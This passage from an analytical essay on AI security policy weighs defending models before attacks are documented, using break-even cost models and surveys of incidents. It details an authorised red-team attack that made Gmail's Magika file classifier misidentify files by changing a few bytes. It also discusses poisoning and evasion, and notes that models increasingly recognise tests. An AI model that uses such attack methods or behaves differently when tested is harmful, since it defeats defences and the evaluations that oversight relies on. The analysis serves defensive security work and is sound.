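Casper and colleagues also distrust the motives behind some calls for evidence. Drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they describe a "deny and delay" strategy that industries followed in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies promoted biased science, then argued that there wasn't enough evidence to act. To show how similar the arguments about AI can sound, Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence without naming the sources and ask the reader to guess the subject. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from the members of Congress who opposed the California AI bill in 2024.

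The three statements sound alike, but an honest request for evidence uses the same words as a dishonest one. Telling them apart requires looking at what people knew at the time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month he vetoed the bill, covers the tobacco and energy cases in detail.

Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one by the American Cancer Society in 1954 found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally confirmed the link in 1964. Tobacco companies' own research had reached the same result, while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute connected rising carbon dioxide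 with melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company publicly called such projections speculative.

The tobacco and oil industries disputed or hid evidence that already existed. Smokers were already dying when the doctor testified in 1965. A security team that finds no recorded attacks has no comparable deaths to cite, and an empty record does not by itself suggest that anyone is hiding victims. In making the comparison, Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies.

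The histories give a reason to ask who holds the data and who would pay for the defence, since this is often the same company. In security, however, companies that sell defences also earn more if customers buy early, so they have reason to make a laboratory result sound urgent.

The ozone layer offers a closer parallel. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, Oreskes and Conway describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer and damage from global warming before anyone had detected either. The predictions prompted people to check whether the damage was happening. A defender who has seen an attack demonstrated but has no record of a real one could likewise start by looking for attempts.

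Unlike a chemical reaction, an attack on an AI model depends on someone choosing to carry it out. Once chemists know the reactions and the quantities released, they can estimate how much ozone will disappear. Researchers who have broken an AI model know that their method works, but they can't tell from this how often attackers will use it, because an attacker might still prefer to steal a password.

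### Models and tests as evidence

Bommasani and colleagues would still count demonstrations as evidence. They argue that evidence-based policy should draw on historical comparisons, computer models, simulations and adversarial testing as well as on harms that have already happened. They write that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. Their view is interesting partly because Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, was also the first author of a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues had criticised for demanding a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy.

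The nuclear example is right about the size of the harm, but it doesn't help estimate the chance that somebody will use the weapon. For most attacks on AI systems, the two sides disagree about that chance. An exact estimate matters less when the harm would be catastrophic, because even a small chance may justify a defence, but whether to defend against fraud or spam can depend on it.

The main example of a missed chance to defend early is the security of the internet. Researchers warned of weaknesses long before November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. He meant to count the computers on the network, but the program compromised 5–10% of them within a day. By then the network's basic conventions were hard to change, and the weaknesses remained when the network became commercial. This supports the claim that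 a defence can become much harder to add once everyone depends on the system.

This example is less useful as a case of acting without documented attacks, because Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that had already recorded 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000. Policymakers had some evidence of harm, and they responded to single incidents instead of reforming the structure. The report's estimate of what this cost is also unclear. It puts the damage to the United States at "millions of dollars annually", but the next sentence puts consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

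The report's success stories raise a similar difficulty, because both relied on recorded harm. Seat belts and building codes are good examples of regulation that left an industry able to thrive. Seat belts also show how slowly a useful measure can spread, since the US didn't require them until 1968, almost a decade after Volvo introduced its modern design in 1959. But people had been dying in car crashes for decades before that design, and builders arrived at today's codes through what Bommasani and colleagues call "significant trial and error".

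Tests of AI systems are also imperfect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested. Tests might therefore miss a dangerous ability, or make a modest one look more useful to an attacker than it is.

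Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The 2025 edition of their report, which the California report quotes, warned that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that they may even be harmful. It makes no policy recommendations, including on whether to act early or wait.

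They describe the evidence as uneven. Researchers have robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity weaknesses, but still rely on models, laboratory studies and theory for some other risks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Deciding whether to defend before the first documented attack is hardest when the defence is expensive and difficult to remove. If a company can install a defence cheaply, measure its effect on ordinary users and take it out again, an early mistake does little harm.

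### A defence that Gmail adopted without a recorded attack

Google made a decision of this kind after its own researchers attacked Gmail's malware detection. Gmail uses a file-type model, Magika, to choose which specialised scanner examines an attachment. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file may go to a scanner meant for something else. By Google's figures, Magika had improved file identification by 12% over the older rules and allowed specialised scanners to examine 11% more files. Its developers had said openly that they had not designed it to resist attack.

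*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* used an unusually realistic threat model. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the version that anybody could download. Anyone could therefore have had the white-box access that is often assumed only for convenience. The researchers had permission from the Gmail team and sent malware only to accounts they controlled.

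Before Google added a defence, researchers could make Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the files. Google then gave Gmail a private version of the model, which scrambles each file's data with a secret key before examining it. A well-equipped attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against this version 20% of the time.

| Version of the model | What the attacker could study | Bytes changed | Success rate |
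|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, as Gmail first used it | The model itself | 13 | 90% |
| Private model, retrained without scrambling | One similar model | 10 | 35% |
| Private model with secret scrambling | 512 similar models | 50 | 20% |

The middle row shows that part of the improvement came from no longer using the public copy. Secrecy alone did not protect the model well, because attackers could raise their success rate again by training more models of their own. With the scrambling, even 512 models were of limited help. The defended model resisted a better-equipped attacker who was allowed larger changes, although the rows are not a controlled comparison because the attacker's knowledge and the number of changed bytes vary together.

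These percentages concern Magika, not Gmail as a whole. The abstract is easy to misread on this point because it connects the 90% figure with sending malware over Gmail. The researchers showed a single proof of concept against the complete system, and it worked only under certain conditions because Gmail has other checks. They also acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of a criminal's effort, since a criminal can change as many as he likes if the file still works. An attacker with full access to the private model or a large budget for trial and error could defeat the defence.

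Google deployed the defence in Gmail even though the researchers write that there are very few cases of real attackers using gradient-based methods against a production system. Their goal was only to make Magika strong enough that it would no longer be the easiest part of the system to attack. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Developing it also took the work of ten researchers and the engineers who helped them, but that effort is spread across a service that scans billions of emails a day.

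The case meets most of the conditions that defenders of precaution have set. The researchers had shown the weakness on the live system, the attacker needed no special access, and the measure took few resources to run. Malware in an email can do serious damage, but it rarely causes the kind of catastrophe Gardiner has in mind. The change was justified even without a risk of catastrophe because Google gave up so little by making it. It is unknown whether the defence has ever stopped an attacker, and the study does not report how many attacks were attempted before or after the change.

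The same demonstration did not justify every defence. The researchers also tried adversarial training, but training Magika to withstand changes of 10 bytes reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it to withstand 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time. The researchers dropped the method, noting that in a service of this size even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users.

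## The case for scaling the defence to expected loss

Google kept the defence that had almost no effect on Gmail's users and dropped the one that would have affected millions of their files. Supporters of the third position want defenders to make this comparison for every preventive measure, with explicit numbers. They ask how frequent or damaging attacks would have to be for the defence to save more than it costs, without requiring a documented attack or proof that the system is safe.

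A defence is worth buying if it costs no more than the expected loss it prevents. For example, a bank with a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million to an attack has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. It should pay up to $100,000 a year for a defence that removes the danger completely, and up to $50,000 a year for one that halves it.

### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to a company choosing between an ordinary model and a robust one that is less accurate on normal inputs. Two of their printed equations contain slips (one drops a factor, the other has a minus sign where a plus belongs), but the correct result follows from their assumptions in a few steps. It needs five quantities:

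- *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy on normal inputs.
- *z* is the accuracy that the company gives up by using the robust model.
- *p* is the attack rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- *cₙ* is the cost of an ordinary error.
- *cₐ* is the cost of an error caused by an attack.

Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Attacks have no special effect on the robust model, so it gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as normal ones. The average cost of errors per input is then:

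Ordinary model: *cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp*

Robust model: *cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)*

Compared with the ordinary model, the robust one saves *cₐp(A − z)* on attacks and loses *cₙ(1 − p)z* on normal inputs. It therefore pays when

*cₐp(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z*

The break-even rate is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal:

*p/(1 − p) = cₙz / (cₐ(A − z))*

Suppose a payment company screens card payments with a model that is 95% accurate, and a robust version would be 90% accurate. If a successful attack cost no more than any other mistake, the two models would break even when the odds of an attack were 0.05/0.90. That means attacks on about 5.3% of payments, or one in 19, which is more than most companies would expect.

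But an attack usually costs more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a bank should have refused. An ordinary borrower may still repay it, voluntarily or under a court order, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. If a successful attack costs the payment company 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even rate falls to about one payment in 1,800.

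These figures overstate the robust model's benefit because they assume that it is as accurate on attacks as on normal inputs. The corrected calculation replaces *A − z* with *s*, the share of attacks that succeed against the ordinary model but fail against the robust one. If the robust model stops only half of the attacks, the company breaks even when about one payment in 1,000 is an attack. The table gives break-even rates for a defence that lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

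| Cost of a successful attack | Defence stops 90% of attacks | Defence stops 50% | Defence stops 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary error | 1 in 19 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 3 |
| 100 times an ordinary error | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10,000 times an ordinary error | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, made a similar calculation from published results for a well-known robust model. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, adversarial training had reduced the model's accuracy on normal images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Treating all errors as equally harmful, they found the robust model was the better choice only if at least 17% of the images were attacks. Under Raff and colleagues' more generous assumption, the same loss of accuracy would give a break-even rate of about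 8%. The first figure is about twice as high because many attacks still get through a real robust model.

The robust model also takes money to build. Raff and colleagues say that training it can easily require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. If the extra cost is *D* and the model will process *N* inputs before the company replaces it, each input has to carry *D/N*, and the condition becomes

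*cₐps > cₙ(1 − p)z + D/N*

Suppose the robust model costs an extra $1 million and stops half of the attacks, an ordinary error costs $1, and a successful attack costs $100. For a company that screens 100 million payments, the extra cost is one cent per payment, which raises the break-even attack rate only slightly, from one in 1,000 payments to about one in 830. For a company that screens 1 million payments, the extra cost is a dollar per payment, and the defence breaks even only if about one payment in 48 is an attack. The defence can therefore be worth the money for a large company but not for a small one facing the same attackers.

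Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model. In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cause equal losses, so a company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal losses. If a successful attack causes 100 times the loss of an ordinary error, the limit rises to almost 48 points under the same formula. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that losses can differ by orders of magnitude and that robust models then become viable.

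The attack rate in the formula should include only the kind of attack the defence is built to stop, so the rate for a model trained to withstand printed eyeglass frames would exclude masks and deepfakes.

### Judging the attack rate by type of attack

Few companies know their attack rate, so Raff and colleagues estimate it using a grid of three types of attack and three levels of attacker knowledge about the model. The type in the middle row covers both copying the model and recovering private information from its training data.

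| Type of attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Model stealing and data recovery | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic, low attack rate | Realistic, medium attack rate | Impractical |

An attack is "realistic" if the attacker could reasonably expect to succeed and a robust model would be an important defence. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company has been negligent, and "impractical" ones require so much information that they would not be worthwhile for the attacker. Companies can address "solvable" attacks with other techniques, such as differential privacy, which adds randomness to a system's answers so that they reveal little about any one person in the data. The US Census Bureau and Google have used it.

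Only two of the nine cells favour a robust model. But Raff and colleagues state that they inferred the entries from each scenario and their own judgement, and that the entries describe an average company. The grid records expert opinion about attack rates, so a company cannot use it as independent evidence that its own rate is low.

Some of the judgements are open to question. Attackers have used model extraction outside research, although Raff and colleagues argue that a thief would find it easier to build a model than to steal one. White-box attacks do not always require privileged access, since anyone could download Gmail's file-type model when researchers attacked it. Raff and colleagues put the rate of such attacks near zero, partly because someone with so much access would have easier options.

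Raff and colleagues also round too quickly in the grid. For poisoning, they enter an attack rate near zero and a large cost per attack, then put the product near zero as well, which follows only if the rate is small enough to offset the cost. In the table of break-even rates, one attack in 100,000 inputs, which is also a rate "near zero", is enough to justify a defence that stops half of all attacks if each success costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary error.

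### How much to spend on security

The best-known economic model of how computer security spending should vary with risk comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains that the Gordon-Loeb model multiplies the probability *v* that someone will breach a set of data by the loss *L* from a breach, which gives the expected loss *vL*. Spending reduces the probability of a breach, but each further dollar reduces it by less, so a company should stop when the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

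In a worked example from the article, a manufacturer has a 20% chance of a breach that would cost it $100 million. The article assumes that the first $1 million spent on security halves that probability, which cuts the expected loss by $10 million. The second million cuts it by a further $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by $1 million. The company stops there because a fifth million would save only $0.7 million.

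A higher chance of a breach does not always justify more spending. Another data set in the example has the same value and an 80% chance of a breach, but receives only $3 million. The article assumes that highly vulnerable data is easier to protect, so the first $3 million reduces the risk to just over 1%, and a fourth million would prevent little further loss. The owner of an AI model that is very easy to fool likewise needs to know how much each dollar would reduce the risk.

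Gordon and Loeb proved that, under two broad classes of assumptions about how spending reduces risk, the optimal security budget is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other cases, but some researchers have found exceptions. A company can use the rule to reject an extravagant budget, but only if it has some idea how large the expected loss is.

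The answer also depends on whose losses count. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues extended the model to include the costs that a breach imposes on other organisations and individuals. Including these costs may make little difference for a spam filter. But a developer whose AI model helped someone release a pathogen would bear only a small part of the harm, so a budget based on the developer's own losses would be far too small.

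### A break-even method from counter-terrorism

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart faced the problem of unknown attack rates when they assessed US security spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Instead of estimating how many terrorist attacks would occur, they calculated how many would have to occur for the spending to pay. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, give the formula:

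break-even number of attacks = cost of security / (loss per attack × reduction in risk)

Mueller and Stewart estimated that annual counterterrorism spending had risen by $75 billion and assumed that the increase reduced the risk by 45%. If a typical attack did $100 million of damage, the new measures would have to deal with 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, or more than four a day, to justify their cost. They considered this wildly implausible, and did not need a precise forecast of terrorism to reach that conclusion.

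The same method can justify spending on a defence. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, calculated that the FBI's $3 billion counter-terrorism budget would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 90% and prevented one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years. They accept that some readers will find this plausible, while others will see September 11 as an aberration. If the budget reduced the risk by only 50%, it would have to prevent one such attack about every 33 years, so the case for it also depends on how much the FBI reduces the risk.

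In AI security, this method replaces a general argument about whether an attack is "realistic" with a more specific one about its rate. If the payment company's break-even rate is one in 1,000, critics of the robust model have to argue that the true rate is lower, and supporters that it is higher. Both can then say what evidence would change their minds.

### When the numbers are guesses

The obvious objection is that a defender needs to know the attack rate when nobody has recorded an attack, which is when the rate is least certain. Samsinger and colleagues concede that in practice neither the attacker nor the defender knows how many inputs the attacker can influence. Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou applied the Gordon-Loeb model to threats driven by AI, and their list of eight persistent problems includes extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach, according to Maryland Smith Research's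 *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). A formula can make such guesses look more reliable than they are. Mueller and Stewart cite a National Research Council review that criticised the Department of Homeland Security for "trusting numbers that are highly uncertain".

Supporters of the method reply that a defender can use ranges. If the payment company's security team believes the attack rate is between one in a million and one in 10,000, it can reject a defence that is justified only at a rate of one in 1,000 or higher, even though its estimate spans a factor of 100. If the range is one in 10,000 to one in 100, the calculation cannot determine whether the defence is justified, but it shows that the team should try to measure the attack rate. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions, which gives a probable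 upper limit on the rate.

This reply works well for frequent attacks that each cost fairly little, such as payment fraud, but less well for rare ones. Mueller and Stewart could compare their break-even numbers with decades of records, including 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who had planned or committed violence in the United States since September 2001. They could also draw on insurance premiums. The median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism in 2009 was $9,541 a year, and they inferred that insurers put the chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000. The government was helping insurers to carry this risk, so the premium may have understated it. A developer worried about an attack that nobody has tried has no comparable record, so an honest range for the attack's rate may be wide enough to include the break-even rate.

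### Attackers who respond to the defence

The break-even formula treats the attack rate as fixed, but attackers can give up, switch targets or improve their methods. In a model of attackers and defenders in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack stops paying once the chance of blocking it exceeds

1 − (cost of the attack / benefit of a successful attack)

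If an attack costs $20 to launch and brings in $100 when it succeeds, a defence that blocks more than 80% of attempts makes it unprofitable. A defence that blocks 85% would prevent more loss than the simple formula gives, because attackers who care only about money would stop trying.

The attack rate in the break-even formula therefore has to be the rate that would occur without the defence. Otherwise a successful defence would appear to be a waste of money. If a company installed a robust model, saw attacks fall to almost nothing and removed the model because it seemed unnecessary, the attacks might return.

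Deterrence may also just move attacks elsewhere. Mueller and Stewart note that a determined terrorist who cannot reach a military base can easily find another target. A fraudster turned away by one payment company can try the next. The first company still gains, but total fraud losses fall by less than it saves.

Other responses by attackers make a defence less valuable. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that attackers can use new AI capabilities to make attacks cheaper. If the cost of the $20 attack fell to $2, the defence would have to block more than 98% of attempts to make the attack unprofitable. In the theoretical model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers use AI to wear down defences. The more a defender invests, the more an attacker gains from further investment, because there is more defence to wear down. The share of attacks stopped,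 *s*, could then fall after the company has paid for the defence.

These models show how a fixed attack rate can mislead, but not by how much. A cautious defender can recalculate the break-even rate with a lower *s* to allow for attackers who adapt. If the defence stops 10% of attacks instead of 50%, it needs about five times as many attacks to break even.

### Very large losses and very small probabilities

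Expected loss is hardest to use for catastrophes. Suppose a safeguard classifier costs a developer $20 million a year and would stop half of the attempts to use the developer's model in a biological attack. If a successful attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the classifier breaks even when one attack would otherwise succeed every 25,000 years. At $10 trillion of damage, the figure is one every 250,000 years. Nobody can say whether the true rate is above or below such numbers, so whoever estimates the damage effectively decides whether the classifier is worth its cost. The same calculation could justify hundreds of other defences against the same catastrophe.

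In discussing this objection, Mueller and Stewart say that the mathematics still works when the loss is huge and the probability is tiny, but that it is difficult to use the result to make a decision. They ask officials to consider all threats, including the common and less harmful ones, instead of planning only for the worst case. They also want the defence to fit the catastrophe that justifies it. They calculate that preventing one nuclear explosion in New York every 30 years, each doing $5 trillion of damage, would justify the $75 billion increase. Anyone who considers that likely, they argue, should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism and not on general protection.

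By this standard, a classifier designed to block help with pathogens does better than a general programme of robust training, because it addresses the specific disaster that justifies its cost. Its developer would still need evidence that the model could give an attacker useful help and that the classifier would block that help. Without that evidence, the case for the classifier would rest entirely on the enormous size of the possible loss.

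Some of the disagreement is about values. More data on attacks would not settle whether society should accept a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe in exchange for lower average losses. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 million. Mueller and Stewart think public officials should be roughly neutral between the two, because money spent on an unlikely disaster could often save more lives elsewhere. But a company that would go bankrupt after losing $1 billion has good reason to pay more than $1 million to avoid the risk. Gardiner's precautionary rule goes further and ignores probabilities altogether when its four conditions are met.

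### The value of waiting for information

A defence can pass the expected-loss test and still be worth postponing. Suppose a company can build a defence against a new attack method for $1.5 million. It believes there is a 20% chance that attackers will adopt the method and cause $5 million in losses in each of the next two years, and an 80% chance that they never will. The defence would prevent an expected loss of $2 million, so building it now has an expected gain of $0.5 million.

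If the company waits a year and builds the defence only if attacks appear, there is an 80% chance it never has to pay for the defence. In the other 20% of cases, it suffers the first year's damage, then spends $1.5 million to save $5 million. The expected gain from waiting is 20% of $3.5 million, or $0.7 million, which is more than the expected gain from building now.

The result changes if the first attacks are more damaging. If they would cost $20 million in the first year, building now brings an expected gain of $3.5 million, while waiting still brings $0.7 million. In general, when *q* is the chance that the attacks will come, *L₁* the damage before the company can respond and *C* the price of the defence, it should build now if

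*qL₁ > (1 − q)C*

The left side is the expected damage from waiting, and the right side is the expected saving from not building a defence that turns out to be unnecessary.

Economists call the ability to postpone an investment a real option, and *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos et al., 2018) applies the idea to computer security. The idea shows when each of the other two positions makes sense. For a new spam trick, *L₁* is small and waiting usually does little damage, while in a biological attack *L₁* might be nearly all of the harm. A low price *C* also favours building the defence early.

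Waiting is useful only if the company learns something in the meantime. Maryland Smith Research notes that companies can update the Gordon-Loeb model's probabilities, losses and effects of spending as new information arrives. In the example, the company knows after a year whether the attacks have begun. If attackers could get past its AI model unnoticed, the company would go a year without protection and still not know whether it needed the defence.

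## What a lack of recorded attacks shows

A lack of publicly recorded attacks can mislead in the same way as a year in which a company detects none of its own. If nobody has published a case of a particular attack, attackers may not have used it, or they may have used it without anyone noticing or disclosing it.

### How far silence should move an estimate

Let *q* be the probability that attacks of a certain kind are taking place, as a defender would judge it before looking at the record. Let *d* be the probability that at least one of those attacks would be on record if they were taking place. An empty record can come about in two ways. Either attacks are happening and nobody has recorded them, which has probability *q(1 − d)*, or there are no attacks, which has probability *1 − q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that attacks are happening despite the empty record is

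*q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)*

Suppose the security team at a payment company thinks there is a 30% chance that fraudsters are manipulating the inputs to its model. If such attacks would almost certainly come to light (*d* = 0.9), an empty record lowers the estimate to about 4%. If they would probably stay hidden (*d* = 0.1), it lowers the estimate only to about 28%. Two people with the same empty record can therefore reasonably disagree about the danger if they disagree about *d*.

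The value of *d* also depends on how many attacks there are. If each attack has an independent chance *r* of being recorded, the chance that at least one of *k* attacks is recorded is *1 − (1 − r)ᵏ*. If *r* is 1%, the chance of at least one record is about 10% for ten attacks and almost 100% for 1,000. A lack of recorded attacks is therefore stronger evidence against widespread attacks than against occasional ones.

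That reasoning fails when all the attacks stay hidden for the same reason. If nobody knows how to recognise a certain kind of attack, it goes unrecorded however often it happens. Gradient-based evasion may be an example, since investigators usually can't tell from a finished phishing page whether its maker computed a change or guessed it.

### Why an attack might stay off the record

Before an attack appears in a public record, somebody usually has to notice that something went wrong, recognise it as an attack and publish the details. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, only about one attack in eight will be recorded.

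The best evidence on whether practitioners would notice an attack comes from *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, for which Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers. None of them reported monitoring their models for attacks, and several did no monitoring at all. Others tracked accuracy or waited for clients to complain. One participant's team compared its current data with data from a month earlier. Mink and colleagues think such checks might reveal an attack that badly damages a model or needs many queries, but that subtle evasion could go undiscovered.

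Some participants would also have looked for attacks in the wrong place. The participant whose team compared its data believed that an attacker would need deep access to the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. But the company let clients send inputs to its models over the internet, and an attacker could probably have built adversarial examples that way.

The interviews can't show how common such gaps are, because Mink and colleagues recruited participants through a freelancing platform and did not aim for a representative sample. Many participants worked on models that few people would have a reason to attack, such as those for forecasting sales or estimating property values. A bank's fraud team may well watch its models more closely. One participant, a defence contractor who handled classified military data, said of attacks on models that "we see it all the time". Outsiders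 can't check this claim, and cases from classified work are unlikely to reach a public catalogue.

Attacks are hard to recognise because models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The survey of 28 organisations mentioned at the start, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), found that security analysts and developers did not know what to expect when someone attacked their systems. A company may also record an attack as something else. In one of the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interviewee described "common criminals" who exploited gaps in AI for semi-automated fraud and had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. A victim might reasonably record these cases as fraud, and a search for attacks on AI would then miss them.

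Companies also have reasons not to publish what they find. In a 2025 survey by HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI models, 45% of organisations said they had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they feared for their reputation. Laws that require reporting could change that for the attacks they cover, but only when a company notices the attack.

### Why an attack might come to light

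Some attacks are hard to hide. Anyone on Twitter could read what users had taught Microsoft's Tay to write, and accountants can trace the money missing after a large fraud.

Attackers can also reveal attacks by sharing their methods. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. One respondent had seen users test which comments triggered spam and abuse filters, then share their findings to help others get past the filters. An investigator who reads the forums where users share such findings could record the attack without the company's help.

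Security firms have a commercial reason to look for new kinds of attack, because discovering one brings publicity and perhaps customers. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on data from more than 625,000 customer organisations and describes the evidence for entirely novel attack types as "limited rather than absent". This finding is mainly about attackers who use AI as a tool, so it provides little evidence about attacks on AI models. It suggests, however, that a firm with broad data and a reason to announce something new had not found much.

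*d* therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of attack. It is probably high for a public campaign to make a chatbot produce insults, and much lower for a slightly altered loan application that a bank's model wrongly approves. Outsiders can look for attacks that leave public traces, as researchers do when they scan web pages for hidden instructions, but they can't scan a company's private training data for poisoned examples.

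### What practitioners have experienced

Grosse and colleagues also asked their 139 respondents whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and eight of these had seen it happen more than four times. The researchers then asked for a short description, which changed the picture considerably:

- Five respondents described an attack on a model, three of them evasion and two poisoning.
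- Six described data breaches, which the researchers assumed had nothing to do with machine learning.
- Four described ordinary computer crime, such as criminals using the company's machines to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine gave no description or one too vague to classify.

Even the five cases are uncertain. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third involved job seekers who sent spam to find out what worked. One report of poisoning was vague. In the other, more specific report, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work.

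Someone looking for sophisticated attackers could easily miss the sabotage case. The saboteurs needed no knowledge of the model, and they already had permission to label the data. Raff and colleagues recommend digitally signing each label to protect it from later tampering, but signatures would not have stopped these saboteurs.

Excluding the two doubtful vehicle cases, three of the 139 respondents (about 2%) described an attack on a model. That figure could be too low, because at least 56 respondents worked for organisations that were only starting to develop models or were still bringing them into production, and so may have had little to attack. It could also be too high, because the researchers recruited partly in online machine learning communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, where people who had experienced an attack may have been more likely to answer.

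Grosse and colleagues present their figures as the first published estimate of real incidents that the media had not covered. If one of the descriptions is accurate, the public record is missing at least one attack. But the descriptions are too short to check, so the incidents don't count as documented attacks.

In their later survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely companies were to notice an attack, which would have given a rough measure of part of *d*. The answers to this and similar questions averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Numbers picked at random would have the same average and quartiles. The researchers decided that the answers contained too little information to use.

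Grosse and colleagues also suggest a less worrying explanation, that researchers may have found so few attacks partly because outsiders have limited access to AI systems. In the later survey, about a quarter of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data, their model, its inputs or its outputs. An outsider would have to break in before attacking these companies' systems, so it is unsurprising if they have no attacks on record. This is a reason to start with a lower *q* in the formula, whatever the value of *d*.

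### The surveys behind the high figures

Security vendors report far more incidents. The best-known figure comes from HiddenLayer (2024), which surveyed 150 IT security and data science leaders and announced that 77% of companies had identified breaches of their AI in the past year. The announcement does not define a breach, but it lists "supply chain attacks", which include delivering ordinary malware through AI files and platforms, as one of the three main types of attack on AI.

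The later editions suggest that this matters a great deal. In HiddenLayer's 2025 edition, 45% of respondents traced breaches to malware in models downloaded from public collections, a larger share than blamed chatbots or other companies' applications. Such malware was again the most cited source in the 2026 edition, at 35%. Infected downloads are a real security problem, but a company needs a malware scanner to stop them, because a robust model would not help.

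The figures are also hard to reconcile. The 2025 edition reported that 74% of organisations "definitely" had a breach in 2024, up from 67% the year before, but HiddenLayer had announced 77% for that earlier year. The 77% may have included less certain answers. According to VentureBeat, the remaining companies were uncertain whether anyone had attacked their models, which would mean that no company in the survey could rule out an attack.

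Other surveys used different questions, and their results differed. HackerOne, which sells security testing for AI, found that a third of companies had experienced an AI security incident, according to Industry Today's *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident*. The table compares HackerOne's result with those of HiddenLayer and of Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey.

| What counted | Who answered | Share reporting it |
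|---|---|---|
| A breach of the company's AI | 150 IT security and data science leaders | 77% |
| "Definitely" an AI breach | 250 IT leaders | 74% |
| An AI security incident | 300 US IT and security professionals | 33% |
| A circumvention of an AI system | 139 machine-learning practitioners | 17% |
| The same, if the description showed an attack on a model | The same 139 practitioners | 4% |

The respondents differ too, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but the share falls from 17% to 4% within a single group after someone reads the descriptions. A Gartner survey that VentureBeat cites shows a similar drop. 41% of organisations reported an AI security incident, but 27% of the incidents were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure and 60% were data compromises by insiders. If each of those organisations had one incident, about 11% of all organisations surveyed suffered a malicious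 attack.

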